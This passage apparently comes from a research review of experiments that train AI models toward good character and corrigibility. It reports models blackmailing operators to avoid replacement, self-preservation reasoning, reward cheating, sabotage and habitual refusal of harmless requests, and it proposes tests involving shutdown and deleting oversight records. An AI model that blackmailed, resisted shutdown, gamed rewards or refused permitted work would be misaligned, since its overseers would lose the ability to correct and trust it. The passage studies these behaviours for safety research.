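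One answer from a model trained on advice shows why the difference matters. Facing replacement, the model rejects blackmail on principle, writing that an AI that blackmails its operators to avoid shutdown is the kind that should be shut down. When it considers technical ways to protect itself, though, it notes that it only has access to email. It then accepts the shutdown as a legitimate decision, but we can't tell from the test what it would have done with more access.

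### Describing the whole character

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. They hoped that if a model had a detailed picture of the character, training it on some of the traits would bring out the rest, much as documents had linked the trained and held-out biases in the reward-model experiment. Training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers suspect it helped that the characters had good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

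Two observations suggest that the models did not fully take on the intended character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Also, after training on the documents, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can describe the intended character well without consistently showing it, which is another reason for caution about questionnaires like Del Pinal and colleagues'.

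To test whether the improvements would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model. They trained one only on ordinary chat and agentic examples. They trained the other three on the constitution documents first, and then each on one of three sets: the same ordinary examples, high-quality harmlessness examples, or answers about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start of this stage continued to do so throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in showing admirable behavior.

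This is encouraging, but the later training pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for breaking their constitution, the models learned to break it.

According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weak evidence of good character, because both were trained on similar scenarios. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the test, which Anthropic published in 2025.

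### Why good training can look weaker than bad training

Training a well-behaved model on a narrow set of bad behaviors can make it recommend crimes, while the same amount of training on good behaviors may barely change its scores. A model that already behaves well has little room to improve, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that bad behavior spreads more easily than good behavior.

In Del Pinal and colleagues' weakest result, the share of safe answers rose from 8% to 64%, about a 20-fold increase in the odds. Suppose training could multiply or divide the odds of good behavior by 20 in any model.

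| Good behavior before training | After good training | After bad training |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 71% |

The model that starts at 98% gains about 2 points from good training and loses 27 from bad training, although the odds change by the same factor. The helpful-only model gains 55 points from good training, which is why a study that starts from such a model can report a large improvement.

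Limited room for improvement can't explain every uneven result. If we treat the scores from the health-only experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues as rates, the odds of good behavior rose 1.4-fold on general misalignment and 4.2-fold on impossible coding tasks. The training therefore seems to have reduced cheating more than general misalignment, even after allowing for the different starting scores.

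Good examples may also be less informative than harmful ones. If a caring assistant and a rule-following one both refuse 99% of harassment requests, 500 refusals leave the odds between them unchanged. Deliberately harmful advice is much more distinctive, because few of the characters a model has learned would give it. Explanations and hard cases can make good examples more distinctive too, which may partly explain why the advice dataset worked despite its small size.

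Bad behavior doesn't spread reliably either, as Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code, so comparing the most striking cases of misalignment with the average result of good training would be misleading. A fairer test would start with a model that behaves well about half the time, train it on matched good and bad answers to the same questions, and compare the changes in log-odds.

Researchers could also compare the internal changes. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity in partly similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. If good training shifted that activity in roughly the opposite directions, that would suggest a shared mechanism.

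### Telling openness to correction from refusing or deferring

To distinguish openness to correction from a habit of refusing or deferring, researchers need situations in which these traits lead to different behavior. No single situation is enough, but a combination can be.

| Situation | Habit of refusing | Habit of deferring | Openness to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks the model to switch off a monitor | declines | complies | declines |
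| The developer tells it to answer harmless questions it has been refusing | keeps refusing | complies | complies, perhaps after objecting |
| A monitor has crashed and nobody has noticed | does nothing | does nothing | reports the crash |
| The developer asks for help with a serious crime, then shuts the model down | declines the first and may resist the second | accepts both | declines the first and accepts the second |

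The model would need real tools and an opportunity to resist, since a model that says it would accept shutdown may only be repeating language from its training. The training data should also leave out situations that closely resemble these. Otherwise, a model could learn the right response to each one without learning what connects them.

Even the full pattern could come from several separate habits, so a stronger test would change what the model believes about oversight. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that safety reviewers rely on "amber files", an invented kind of record, to check what AI systems have done. They could train a second copy on documents saying that accountants use amber files for routine bookkeeping. They would then ask both copies to free up disk space, with deleting the amber files as the easiest way.

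A model that wants to remain open to correction should protect the files, or at least ask before deleting them, more often when it believes reviewers need them. A model that had only learned to refuse harmful requests or obey instructions would have no reason to act differently based on that belief. As in Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the documents would have to avoid describing how AI systems behave. Researchers should also test the model from before the ethical training, because that training could not have caused a difference that already existed.
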